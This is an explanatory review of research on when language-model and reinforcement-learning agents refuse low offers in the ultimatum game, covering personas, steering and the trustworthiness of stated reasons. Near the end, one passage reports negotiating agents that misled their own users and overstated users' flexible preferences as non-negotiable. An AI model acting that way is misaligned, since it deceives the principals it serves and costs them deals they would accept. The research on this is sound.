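In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) let agents play both roles against each other. Their simulation, Light Society, uses language models to play the members of a large population. Each agent gets a written profile based on a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. One profile describes a 60-year-old married woman who works in sales in Andorra and considers herself lower middle class.

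In a single round of the ultimatum game, these agents offered 41 percent on average, close to the human figure. Guan and colleagues then had 300 pairs play ten rounds each. The average offer fell from 40 percent in the first round to 27 percent in the last. The refusal rate peaked at 19 percent in round seven, then dropped to around 2 percent by the end.

Agents refused low offers much more often than high ones. Guan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents gave up money to punish unfair proposers. However, the refusal rates they plot for each offer size combine all 3,000 offers from the ten-round game, so some refusals may have been attempts to get better offers in later rounds.

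The last round is more informative because refusing can't lead to a better offer later. Average offers were much lower than at the start, yet the agents accepted almost all of them. If refusals came mainly from a fixed tendency to reject low shares, we would expect more refusals in this round. The agents may have accepted because refusing could no longer get them a better offer, provided they had information that the game was about to end. But proposers had also had nine rounds to adjust to what their partner would accept, and responders may have adapted to lower offers. We can't tell these explanations apart from the refusal rate alone.

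Guan and colleagues compare the pattern with repeated games between people, but human results vary, and offers did not fall like this in the 100-round experiment that Güth and Kocher describe. A model that plays a sales worker in Andorra may be predicting what such a person would do, which may differ from how it would bargain for a firm. Guan and colleagues don't name the model that played this game, and in a related trust game they found that the average amounts differed between models.

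Models may also give some human-like results because their training text discusses the ultimatum game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested refused more offers when researchers steered them towards sadness or disgust, as people do, and suggests that the models may be repeating a well-known result. Araujo and Uhlig concluded from the reasons their models wrote that copying published experiments played little or no role. But a model can reproduce a familiar pattern without mentioning its source, so the written reasons can't show whether the models were copying.

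### What newer models do

Few published results show how often the strongest models of 2026 refuse low offers. Most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment were small enough to run on a laptop, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of a model from 2025. Polachek and colleagues included more capable models, but only as proposers.

In *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (June 2026), Gu reported repeating Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, using the same sums and pairings. These are products that people use, although companies often change the model behind a product name. The study has 8,532 responder observations, about ten times what ten repetitions of each version would produce if each gave one answer, so the observations may not all be independent.

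The five products differed less from one another than Araujo and Uhlig's six models did. The products' average offers all fell between 30 and 47 percent, with none of the extremely generous or near-zero offers of the earlier experiment. As responders, all five asked for a smaller share as the sum grew.

All five products also demanded more when they acted for a human, by 11 to 26 percentage points. Since a minimum share can't be below zero, each product's average minimum for a human must have been at least 11 percent. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, by contrast, five of the six models demanded slightly or substantially less for a human than for themselves.

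Gu suggests that training on human feedback has led the models to behave as if they were human, not merely to prefer the outcomes that people prefer. The evidence is indirect because Gu compared finished models and did not vary their training. The results could also come from norms in the training text about how to treat and represent people. Whatever the cause, such an agent would be more likely to refuse a low offer when bargaining for a person than when playing for itself.

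## Are language models' refusals made for reasons of fairness?

So far, experiments have not shown that language models refuse low offers out of fairness. Some models' refusals fit the standard equation for inequity aversion, but they would fit it equally well if the models were imitating people, recalling published results or giving the answer the user seemed to want. A few researchers have begun to distinguish between these explanations by disguising the game or altering a model's internal activity, though most of their work concerns how models divide money rather than when they refuse offers.

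### Turning refusals into an envy parameter

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) measured inequity aversion in nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, but later papers such as *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* use the same method.

Ross and colleagues first checked whether each model could work out what both players would get from an offer. Six of the nine passed by giving valid answers more than 80 percent of the time. They then presented each of the six with a range of whole-dollar offers, repeating each offer 100 times. They defined a model's threshold as the smallest offer it accepted more than half the time.

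In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a responder with envy parameter α has a minimum acceptable share of *s* = α / (1 + 2α). To get α from a threshold, we turn this around. Multiplying both sides by 1 + 2α gives *s* + 2α*s* = α, so *s* = α(1 − 2*s*), and

α = *s* / (1 − 2*s*)

A threshold of 20 percent, for example, gives 0.2 / 0.6, or an α of about 0.33.

Most of the models had a lower α than people do, which means they accepted offers that many people would refuse. Because offers changed in whole-dollar steps, these estimates of α are, if anything, too high. With $10 to divide, a responder that refuses $2 and accepts $3 gets an α of 0.75, although any value between 0.33 and 0.75 would produce the same choices.

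The exception was Llama 2 13B, which refused every offer. Ross and colleagues describe its α as extremely large and leave it off their chart. But no value of α makes an equal split worse than getting nothing, so the equation can't describe a responder that refuses everything. Llama 2 13B probably failed to play the game properly.

The same formula can be applied to the average thresholds that Araujo and Uhlig measured in newer models. The values of α in this table come from putting those averages into the formula and are not Araujo and Uhlig's own.

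| Model | Average minimum share (%) | Envy parameter (α) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 16.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7 | 7.1 |

Fehr and Schmidt assumed a mix of people with an average α of 0.85, so four of the six models look much less envious than people. Mistral's α is about eight times that average, but the ratio is misleading because small differences in the threshold produce huge differences in α as the threshold approaches half. A threshold of 45 percent gives an α of 4.5, one of 48 percent gives 12, and at exactly half the formula divides by zero.

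### Why a good fit does not show a motive

Every threshold below half corresponds to exactly one value of α, so the formula fits any responder that has such a threshold. A one-line program that refuses any offer under 30 percent has an α of 0.75, but the program has no concern for fairness, and its α is only another way of writing the 30 percent threshold.

As with people, α is informative only if it also predicts what the responder does under other conditions. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, the minimum share a responder will accept doesn't depend on the size of the sum. But DeepSeek accepted a smaller share as the sum grew, so its α fell from about 0.33 at $10 to 0.04 at $10,000. This alone doesn't rule out a concern for fairness, since people also accept smaller shares when the stakes are very high.

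When the small Llama model played for itself against another AI for $1,000, its threshold gave an α of about 0.04. But it advised a human to refuse anything below half, which no finite α can produce. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so a fixed dislike of inequality can't explain both answers.

Fitting α also assumes that a model has consistent preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak and colleagues tested this, partly by checking whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were more consistent. Those that answered immediately often failed basic checks, so a precise α fitted to their choices may describe little more than noise.

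### Four explanations and what they predict

At least four explanations could account for a model's refusals:

- **A preference for fairness.** The model's choices depend on how equal the result is, or on how the proposer behaved, and they do so across many settings.
- **Imitation of people.** The model writes what a person would probably say. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that human-like refusals may come from training data in which human text dominates.
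- **Recall of experiments.** The model recognizes the ultimatum game and reproduces the published result.
- **A guess at what the user wants.** A model trained on human feedback may refuse because refusing looks principled, or accept because the prompt seems to call for making money.

Models can produce human-like refusals without a stake in the outcome. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), researchers had a language model write examples of how a human responder behaves, then trained a separate agent to copy them. The agent refused offers below 20 percent, and the proposer settled on offering $2 out of $10. When the examples showed a "fair" responder instead, offers settled at around half. In both cases, the agent learned to refuse from the language model's descriptions of people.

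To separate the explanations, researchers can change the game and see whether the refusals change with it. The table gives rough predictions.

| Explanation | Same choices in an unfamiliar story | New wording, but a recognizable game | Chance picks the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for fairness | Refusals continue | Little change | Refusals continue if the model dislikes inequality, and fall if it punishes unkind choices |
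| Imitation of people | Refusals match what people do in such a story | Changes if the wording suggests a different kind of person | Refusals fall, as they do among people |
| Recall of experiments | Refusals become rare or erratic | Little change | Refusals fall only if the model also recalls experiments with random offers |
| Guess at what the user wants | Depends on which answer the story seems to favor | Changes if the wording hints at a preferred answer | Little change without such a hint |

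Having chance pick the split was one of the most useful tests with people, but it is less useful with language models, because a model that refuses fewer random offers may care about the proposer's intentions or may be copying people who do. Researchers do not seem to have run this test on language models yet. The closest substitute is Araujo and Uhlig's comparison of human and AI proposers, but an AI proposer, unlike chance, still chooses the split and keeps the rest.

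Presenting the same choice in an unfamiliar story can better show whether a model refuses out of fairness. For example, suppose two contractors will receive a $1,000 bonus only if both sign the same form. One fills in $850 for herself and $150 for the other, then leaves for the airport, and the form expires that evening. The model plays the second contractor. The choices and payoffs match the ultimatum game, but nothing in the wording suggests it. If a model refuses 15 percent in the standard game but signs the form, it probably doesn't have a general preference for fairness.

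Imitation and preference may also be hard to separate in principle. If a model has learned from human text to refuse unequal splits, and does so reliably in every setting, we could reasonably say that it prefers fairness and acquired that preference through imitation. A firm that uses the model as its agent mainly needs to know whether the model would still refuse unequal offers in a real negotiation.

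### Disguising the game

Many experiments make the game easy to recognize. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* tells the model that it is taking part in an economic experiment called the Ultimatum Game. A prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out the name but calls the players "Proposer" and "Responder". It also includes an example in which the responder accepts $40 out of $100, which could influence the threshold the model gives.

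Ross and colleagues left out the name of the game and the usual names for the players, but kept the familiar rules. They acknowledge they can't rule out that the models had memorized the original studies.

In *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026), Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues had open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, divide money in dictator-style games. Most models chose close to an equal split, but the models kept more for themselves when the researchers hid the economic context, for instance by presenting the decision as a currency exchange. Even switching from the first to the third person changed the results.

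This suggests that the equal splits depended on cues in the prompt, as they would if the models were either recalling research or guessing what the user wanted. Cook and colleagues also found that some models referred to the economics literature in their written reasoning, so at least some had learned about the relevant research.

But the disguise may also have removed the reason to share. A fair-minded person who splits $100 equally with a stranger wouldn't give away half of it when exchanging currency, because nobody else has an obvious claim to the money. A model with a real preference for fairness might therefore change its answer too. These games also measure only how much a model gives, not whether it would turn down a low offer, because nobody could refuse in them.

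Cook and colleagues estimate that models are more averse to inequality than people are, while Ross and colleagues found that models show less envy than people do. These results are compatible because inequity aversion has two parts. Sharing money reflects a dislike of being ahead (β), while refusals depend on a dislike of being behind (α), so a model could share generously and still accept almost any offer.

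Recall of famous results doesn't explain everything models do. People usually ask more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it. This "endowment effect" is among the best-known findings in behavioral economics, so we would expect models to show it if they simply reproduced famous results. In an experiment on buying and selling, every model Tak and colleagues tested did the opposite. One version of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, asked $5.17 on average to sell everyday items and offered $7.89 to buy them. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to name a "fair" price even when the task calls for a self-interested one.

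### Making a model sad or disgusted

People refuse unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted, even if something unrelated to the offer caused the feeling. Tak and colleagues tested whether models show the same pattern.

The totals ranged from $5 to $15, and the offers for each total were every whole-dollar amount from $1 up to just under half. That makes 47 unequal offers. The models received each offer in one of several wordings and answered with one word, "accept" or "reject". Some wordings also included an instruction to maximize the model's payoff.

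The researchers induced emotions in two ways. In the first, they wrote the emotion into the prompt, using a character description or a short scene. In the second, they left the prompt neutral and added a steering vector, a set of numbers built to represent a particular emotion, to the model's internal activity while it produced its answer.

Both emotions raised refusals in most models. The clearest exception was a version of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, in which the emotions had a weaker effect or lowered refusals.

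Tak and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from text about the game. This is plausible when the emotion is in the prompt, since describing the model as sad can bring up what it learned about sad people in training. The steering vector contains no words, so a similar result there is harder to explain as simple recall. But the vector may still activate the same learned associations between sadness and refusal.

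The experiment also can't show that the emotions made the models more sensitive to unfairness. Every offer was below half, and the main measure combines them into one refusal rate, so a model that had become more likely to answer "reject" to anything would produce the same result. This is plausible because in a separate task, a prompt that induced fear led Qwen3 to reject every gamble, however favorable. The case for a link with fairness would be stronger if the experiment had included equal and generous offers and sadness had raised refusals only for low ones.

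### Altering fairness inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues searched the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B for the source of its generous choices. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into simpler patterns, or features, many of which correspond to recognizable ideas.

Zhang and colleagues first had the model play the dictator game with pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, which made the player either generous or selfish. The model gave away 49 percent of the money in the generous version and 22 percent in the selfish one. They then picked out the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the two versions. Some of these features made the model more likely to write words such as "split" and "equal", while others made "zero" and "minimal" more likely.

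To test whether the features affected the choice, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing an equal number of features from a comparison group reduced it by 0.6 points.

The result most directly relevant to refusals came from a steering vector that the researchers built from these features. They added it while the model played the ultimatum game with no assigned character. Steering towards generosity raised both the proposer's offers and the lowest offer the responder would accept.

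A purely generous responder would accept lower offers, because accepting them lets the proposer keep most of the money. The vector made the model give more and demand more, which is closer to a preference for equal splits. This is probably the best evidence so far that something inside a model connects its refusals to its behavior in other games.

The result has at least two other possible explanations. One is that the vector may make the model favor numbers near half of the total. As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three puzzles with numerical answers and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which left little room for the model's answers to shift towards half. A better control would be a question with no correct answer and no second person, such as how much of 100 units to save for next month.

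The vector also came from prompts about generous and selfish characters, so it may represent what the model has learned about how such characters behave. We would expect this if the model were imitating people.

Steering can also have complicated effects. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a vector for altruism to raise a model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Steering gently in the opposite direction made the model slightly more selfish, but steering harder made it offer more again, in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. Strong steering may disrupt a model's normal processing in ways that have little to do with its preferences.

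### Can we trust the reasons a model gives?

Asking a model why it refused an offer is the simplest way to find out, but several experiments show why its answer is only weak evidence.

Ross and colleagues had each model write a calculation, then its decision, then its reason. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so a reason it writes after the decision can't have influenced that decision. Araujo and Uhlig put the reasons first, which allows them to affect the number that follows but doesn't guarantee that they do.

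Models also sometimes act against their own explanations. Ross and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo faced possible losses in a gambling task, it made riskier choices than its stated strategy implied.

Tak and colleagues' experiments offer a more direct check, because the researchers knew what they had changed. When they put fear into the prompt, one example of the model's reasoning identified a gamble as having the higher expected value but rejected it because "the user wants me to show fear". This fits the fourth explanation, a guess at what the user wants, though the prompt came close to requesting fear. When they induced fear with a steering vector, the reasoning instead expressed fear and gave it as the reason to avoid risk, without mentioning the vector. Tak and colleagues warn that a model can use its reasoning to justify an emotion induced by someone else.

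Some of Cook and colleagues' models cited the economics literature on the ultimatum game when giving reasons for their answers. A model that does this has clearly recognized the game, though we can't tell how much that affected its answer.

A model's stated reason for refusing an offer is most useful as a prediction that researchers can test. Suppose a model refuses $2 out of $10 and explains that the proposer chose to keep $8. If that is the real reason, the model should accept $2 more often when a coin toss sets the split, or when the proposer could not have offered more. Researchers could also delete or rewrite the explanation before the model gives its decision. If the model still refuses as often, the explanation probably had little effect on the decision.

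## How do instructions and assigned personalities change what an agent accepts?

Instructions can greatly change how an agent answers a low offer, but mainly when they address refusal directly. Telling a model that it is selfish or fair-minded has a weaker effect, which varies by model. One reason is that a personality description often doesn't specify whether the agent would give up money to punish someone.

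Developers usually put instructions and assigned personalities in a system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation starts. A firm that uses an agent to buy a van might write "maximize your payoff", "never accept less than 40 percent of the surplus" or "you are a tough negotiator who values fairness". Each of these leaves the model something different to work out.

### Goals, rules and personas

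A rule such as "never accept less than 40 percent" sets the minimum acceptable share directly. If the total is available, the model only has to check whether the offer is at least 40 percent of it.

A model given a goal such as "maximize your payoff" must work out for itself the lowest offer to accept. In a single ultimatum game, accepting any positive offer best serves this goal, so the instruction amounts to setting the envy parameter, α, to zero. In a longer negotiation, the same goal can justify refusing an offer, because a better one may follow. An agent that rejects 20 percent in the first round and accepts it in the last may be following the same instruction both times.

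A persona prompt describes a character and leaves the model to predict what that character would do. A person who values fairness might refuse 20 percent because it is unequal, or accept it because refusing would leave both players with nothing. The details of the description therefore matter. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, describing the responder as "fair" led to much larger offers.

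### Seventeen models at five levels of selfishness

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, tested persona prompts on 17 open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The models played a single round for a hypothetical €40. Proposers chose between an equal split and one that gave them €32 and the responder €8. Every responder had to accept or refuse the €8 offer, which is 20 percent of the total.

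The personas came from the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. At level 1, the prompt described someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain. At level 5, it described someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests and may enjoy other people's suffering. Ferraz and colleagues collected more than 400,000 decisions using two settings for the randomness of the models' replies, and found that the setting made almost no difference.

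| Persona | Proposers offering an equal split (%) | Responders accepting 20 percent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (least selfish) | 91 | 69 |
| Level 2 | 77 | 78 |
| Level 3 | 42 | 92 |
| Level 4 | 18 | 86 |
| Level 5 (most selfish) | 17 | 75 |

(The level 2 figure for responders follows from the other four levels and the overall average.)

All 17 models offered fewer equal splits as the persona became more selfish. Acceptance among responders rose until level 3 and then fell, ending only about 6 points above where it started.

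Individual models differed widely from these averages. Five models accepted every offer at every level, while a version of Llama 2 accepted only 20 percent of offers overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) also reported the level at which each model began to refuse more than half of the time. Eleven models never did, five already did with the least selfish persona, and Qwen 2.5 started at level 4.

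Ferraz and colleagues estimate that the persona alone explains 4 percent of the variation in responders' decisions, compared with 37 percent for proposers. Another 26 percent of the variation among responders comes from personas affecting different models in different ways. So personas did change what many responders accepted, but the changes partly cancelled out when averaged across models.

In a smaller check with two more capable models, GPT-5.1 accepted the 20 percent offer whatever its persona. GPT-4.1 accepted at some levels and refused at others, with no clear pattern.

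### Selfish people refuse more often

Ferraz and colleagues compared the models with 4,166 people whom the psychologists Hilbig and Thielmann had studied in the same game. Overall, the models accepted 80.0 percent of offers and the people 81.0 percent. (The earlier version gives 80.4 percent for the models because it includes runs without a persona.)

We can't infer much about any one model from the close match, because the models' rates ranged from 20 to 100 percent. The people in Hilbig and Thielmann's study were also unusually willing to accept. In Xiao and Houser's experiment, 60 percent of responders refused offers of 20 percent or less when they couldn't send a message. Fewer people may have refused in Hilbig and Thielmann's study because Hilbig and Thielmann used hypothetical money and recruited visitors to a website that offers a free test of the trait.

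The paper states in its introduction that selfish people accept unequal offers more readily, but reports in its results that they refuse more often. The figures support the second claim, because acceptance was 76 percentage points lower in the most selfish group than in the least selfish group. Fewer than a quarter of the most selfish people can therefore have accepted.

The trait of selfishness includes a willingness to harm others as well as a desire for money, so it is not strange that these people refused even though it cost them €8. Ferraz and colleagues note that people who score high on the trait also tend to punish in a game where punishing is free.

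The same trait made proposers less generous. The share of people offering an equal split fell from 90 percent in the least selfish group to 34 percent in the most selfish. So most of the highest scorers refused a split that most people like them would have proposed. Their refusals look more like retaliation than a commitment to equality, which is another reason not to treat a refusal as evidence of fairness.

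### Why the personas moved responders so little

Ferraz and colleagues suggest that personality matters most when a situation is ambiguous. A proposer has to guess what the responder will accept, while a responder chooses between €8 and nothing. They also suspect that training has made the models accept by default, and that a persona can't easily change this when the payoffs are so clear.

In the earlier version, Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the first explanation. The people in the comparison faced the same clear payoffs, yet their personality strongly predicted whether they accepted an offer.

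A simpler explanation is the wording of the personas, since a model could follow either one faithfully and still accept. A character who rarely harms others has a reason to accept because refusing would cost the proposer €32, and a ruthlessly selfish character has one because €8 is better than nothing. The main reason to refuse is to punish the proposer, and the descriptions never mention punishing anyone for an unfair offer.

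Results from a second set of prompts support this reading. Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the personas for five of the models to state each character's view of low offers. They described the least selfish responder as believing that "letting greedy behavior go unpunished enables more exploitation", and the most selfish one as seeing no value in costly punishment. They also told every responder that this was its only chance to punish the proposer.

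The new prompts reversed the average relationship between selfishness and acceptance in these five models. With the original prompts, more selfish responders tended to accept less. The average correlation, on a scale from −1 to +1, was −0.29, close to the −0.31 found in people. With the new prompts it was +0.46. The models could clearly refuse in character once the prompt connected the character to refusing. But the new prompts almost told the models what to do, and moved all five further from human acceptance rates.

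Testing only one offer also limits what the experiment can show. If a persona raised a model's minimum acceptable share from 5 to 15 percent, the model would still accept a 20 percent offer. Such shifts are quite possible, since several of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested had average thresholds below 20 percent. We would need to test a range of offers to see them.

Ferraz and colleagues put more weight on the reasons the models gave. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 percent of explanations at level 1 and 9 percent at level 5, while words about personal gain became more common. Responders' choices changed much less, so the researchers conclude that the personas altered what the models wrote but not what motivated them.

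That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A cooperative character and a greedy one can accept the same €8 for different reasons. The models also wrote their explanations after their decisions, and the prompt told them to base those explanations on their assigned personality, which was almost certain to change their vocabulary.

How the models behaved without a persona is less clear. The difference between the averages in the two versions of the paper implies that these agents accepted about 82 percent of offers. But they aren't a neutral baseline, because their instructions gave them the goal of considering only the payoff and the chance of acceptance. The responder's prompt printed in the earlier version also includes a question about which split to propose, perhaps by mistake, so we can't be sure what question these agents answered.

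### Greedy and selfless agents over several rounds

Sreedhar and Chilton assigned personalities to language model agents in the ultimatum game and reported human-like play. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) built on that work in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, giving each agent a greedy, fair or selfless persona. They ran 2,700 games with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

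The agents divided $10. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds. If they had no deal by the end, both got nothing. Refusing in an early round was therefore a way to ask for more, and the responder lost nothing by it unless the talks failed.

Two agents with fair personas always reached a deal, almost always in the first round. A greedy proposer and a selfless responder reached a deal in 95 percent of games, and two greedy agents did so in about 94 percent. Greedy personas led to more haggling but rarely prevented a deal.

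Yadav and colleagues expected greedy responders to hold out for at least 60 percent and selfless ones to settle for 40 percent or less. The agents nearly always chose a strategy that suited their persona, but the shares of greedy and selfless agents fell short of these expectations. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences keeps models from playing extreme characters fully.

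Part of the gap may simply come from the benchmarks. Yadav and colleagues expected greedy proposers to start by keeping at least 70 percent. A greedy responder who faces such a proposer gets 60 percent only if the proposer gives way almost completely. Otherwise, the responder must accept less or get nothing. The researchers also set the benchmarks by judgment, drawing on earlier research, and did not measure how greedy people play, so greedy people might fall short of them too.

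In the same experiment, Yadav and colleagues tested theory-of-mind prompts, which are instructions to think through the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions, those of the other player, or both. They report that these prompts brought the agents closer to the expected shares than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. However, repeated games with the same model are not fully independent, and when the researchers accounted for this, most of the effects of reasoning method disappeared, while the effects of the personas largely remained.

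### When the user stays involved

In all of these experiments, agents received instructions once and then played alone. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what changes when an agent can talk to its user during the negotiation. It covers 11,200 negotiations across seven games with eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

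In one condition, each agent read a description of its user's preferences and bargained without consulting the user. In the other, one agent had to ask its user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, about those preferences. It could consult the user again at any point and needed the user's consent to close a deal.

In one game, a longer version of the ultimatum game, two agents took turns proposing how to split $100. Agents with a user earned 25.9 percent more in this game than agents without one, so an agent that would otherwise have earned $50 would earn about $63. Across all seven games, the average gain was 13.7 percent.

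Agents with a user also held out longer. They made an average of 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for agents without a user, so they turned down more of the other side's proposals before agreeing. They also made smaller concessions in six of the seven games.

The higher earnings depended on what the user told the agent. When the user took part in the opening consultation but gave only neutral replies afterward, the average gain fell to 7.0 percent. When the user gave neutral replies throughout, such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 9.6 percent more when another copy of itself played the user, so the benefit can't come entirely from having a more capable model as an adviser, though some of it could.

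Some agents were stricter than their users wanted. Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 3 percent of negotiations without a user and 17 percent of those with one. In one case, a user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". This tactic was almost unrelated to earnings. An agent that acts on such a demand could refuse a deal that its user would have accepted.

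In about 13 percent of negotiations, the agent also misled its own user, either by saying something that didn't match the negotiation or by leaving out an important alternative. The rate was 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Another language model identified these cases, so the figures depend on its judgment. One agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Asking for the user's consent is therefore a weak safeguard against bad deals if the user learns about the offers only from the agent.

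### Does training for helpfulness make models yield?

A model may learn to be accommodating in negotiations if the people who rate its answers during training favor polite and accommodating ones. Ferraz and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues both suggest something like this. Araujo and Uhlig attribute some models' offers of more than half the money to the risk of refusal, though this kind of training might also seem to explain them.

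Training is a plausible explanation for how agents respond to offers, but researchers have used it to explain opposite results. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that training keeps acceptance high, and also that safety training may explain why acceptance falls at the two most selfish levels. Gu says training on human feedback makes AI products demand more, rather than yield, when they bargain for a person. Testing the explanation would require a more specific prediction.

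An agent that wants to help its principal should bargain hard against the other side, but training may teach models to please whoever is talking to them, including an opponent in a negotiation. If so, a prompt that makes clear whom the agent represents might make it firmer. Pan and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. Agents earned more with an active user, but representing a passive user made no difference to their earnings.

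Instructions can override at least some of whatever training contributes. The rewritten personas made models refuse, and an active user made them hold out longer, both without further training for bargaining profit.

Researchers could test directly whether helpfulness training makes models accept lower offers by giving the same model a range of offers before and after each stage of its training. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue the prompt instead of answering it, so they could measure how likely the model is to produce "accept" or "reject" as its next word. If helpfulness training has this effect, the lowest offer the model accepts should fall after that stage, and by more than it does after a similar amount of training on unrelated material.

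Ferraz and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training for helpfulness. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, which its makers trained to comply with requests that the standard version turns down. It accepted only 20 percent of offers, the lowest rate among the 17 models, as we would expect if the usual safety training makes models yield. But Ferraz and colleagues did not test the standard version, and in Ross and colleagues' experiment Llama 2 13B rejected every offer. The frequent rejections may be a quirk of Llama 2 models, or a sign that they struggle with the game.

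## What do agents trained on their own payoff learn to refuse?

An agent that learns only from the money it earns learns to accept almost any offer in a one-shot ultimatum game. When the game repeats, the agent can learn to refuse low offers if refusing leads to better offers later. Neither result requires concern for fairness, so these agents show how much refusal self-interest alone can produce.

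### How the learning works

Most of these agents are far simpler than language models. Many use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. The agent keeps a table of numbers, called Q-values, that estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, or state. For a responder, the state could be the size of the offer, and the actions are accepting and refusing.

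Each round has four steps:

1. The agent looks up the Q-values for its current state.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. Occasionally, perhaps 1 percent of the time, it picks an action at random, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.
3. It receives a reward and moves to a new state.
4. It updates the Q-value of the action it took.

The update is

new *Q* = old *Q* + η × (*r* + γ × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

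Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and "best next *Q*" is the highest Q-value in the new state. The learning rate, η, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets how much future rewards count. (Researchers usually write the learning rate as α, but that letter already stands for the envy parameter.)

In a single ultimatum game, nothing happens after the responder's answer, so the future term is zero. Suppose the responder is offered $2 out of $10, the learning rate is 0.1 and both Q-values start at zero. The first time the responder accepts, the Q-value of accepting rises to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. It rises to 0.38 after the second acceptance and 0.54 after the third, and gradually approaches 2. Refusing earns nothing and its Q-value stays at zero, so the agent prefers accepting from the first acceptance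 onward.

Different starting values can delay this result but don't change it. If the Q-values start at 5 for refusing and 2 for accepting, each refusal lowers the value of refusing by 10%, and the agent refuses nine times before it switches to accepting.

Repeating the game makes no difference if the proposer's offers don't depend on the responder's earlier choices. The agent's future reward is then the same whether it accepts or refuses, so accepting is worth $2 more however much the agent values the future.

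### When refusing pays

Now suppose the proposer reacts to refusals. It offers $2 in every round until the responder refuses once, and $5 in every round after that. The game has no fixed end. A responder that always accepts earns

2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2 / (1 − γ)

A responder that refuses the first offer and accepts from then on earns

0 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5γ / (1 − γ)

A patient agent refuses the offer even though its reward contains only its own money. Refusing is worth more than accepting when 5γ > 2, so the discount factor γ must exceed 0.4. At γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 45 and accepting is worth 20. At γ = 0.3, refusing is worth about 2.1 and accepting about 2.9.

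An agent gains by refusing an offer when its discount factor, γ, is greater than the current offer divided by the later one. If refusing raises later offers to $5, the agent needs a γ above 0.8 to refuse $4 but only above 0.2 to refuse $1. It therefore refuses small offers more readily, as people do. However, it treats an equal split like any other offer. If refusing $5 would raise later offers to $8, it would refuse $5 whenever γ was above 0.625.

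These results depend heavily on how the proposer reacts. If it raised its offer only after three refusals, the discount factor would have to exceed about 0.74 for refusing to earn the responder more than accepting. If it never raised its offer, every refusal would cost the responder $2. If both players cared only about money and knew which round was the last, backward induction would again predict low offers and no refusals in every round.

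Researchers often build players' reactions into their models of the repeated game. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), for example, each player responds to the other's last move. A more demanding test is to let the proposer learn too and see whether it offers more.

### Two agents that learn from each other

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had pairs of Q-learning agents play for more than 100 million rounds. The proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 percent of the total. The responder chose its minimum acceptable share from the same three percentages, without seeing the offer. Each agent knew both choices from the previous round and was rewarded only with its own payoff.

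When the agents learned slowly (η = 0.1), most pairs settled on an equal split if they valued the future highly (γ = 0.9), but they settled on the low offer if they gave it little weight (γ = 0.1). A very high learning rate made behavior erratic because each new result erased most of what the agents had learned.

The size of the low offer also mattered. Zheng and colleagues varied it while keeping the discount factor at 0.9. The last column of the table divides the low offer by an equal share, as in the example above.

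| Low offer (% of the total) | Choices that were equal splits | Discount factor above which refusing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost all | 0.2 |
| 25 | About 80% | 0.5 |
| 45 | About half | 0.9 |

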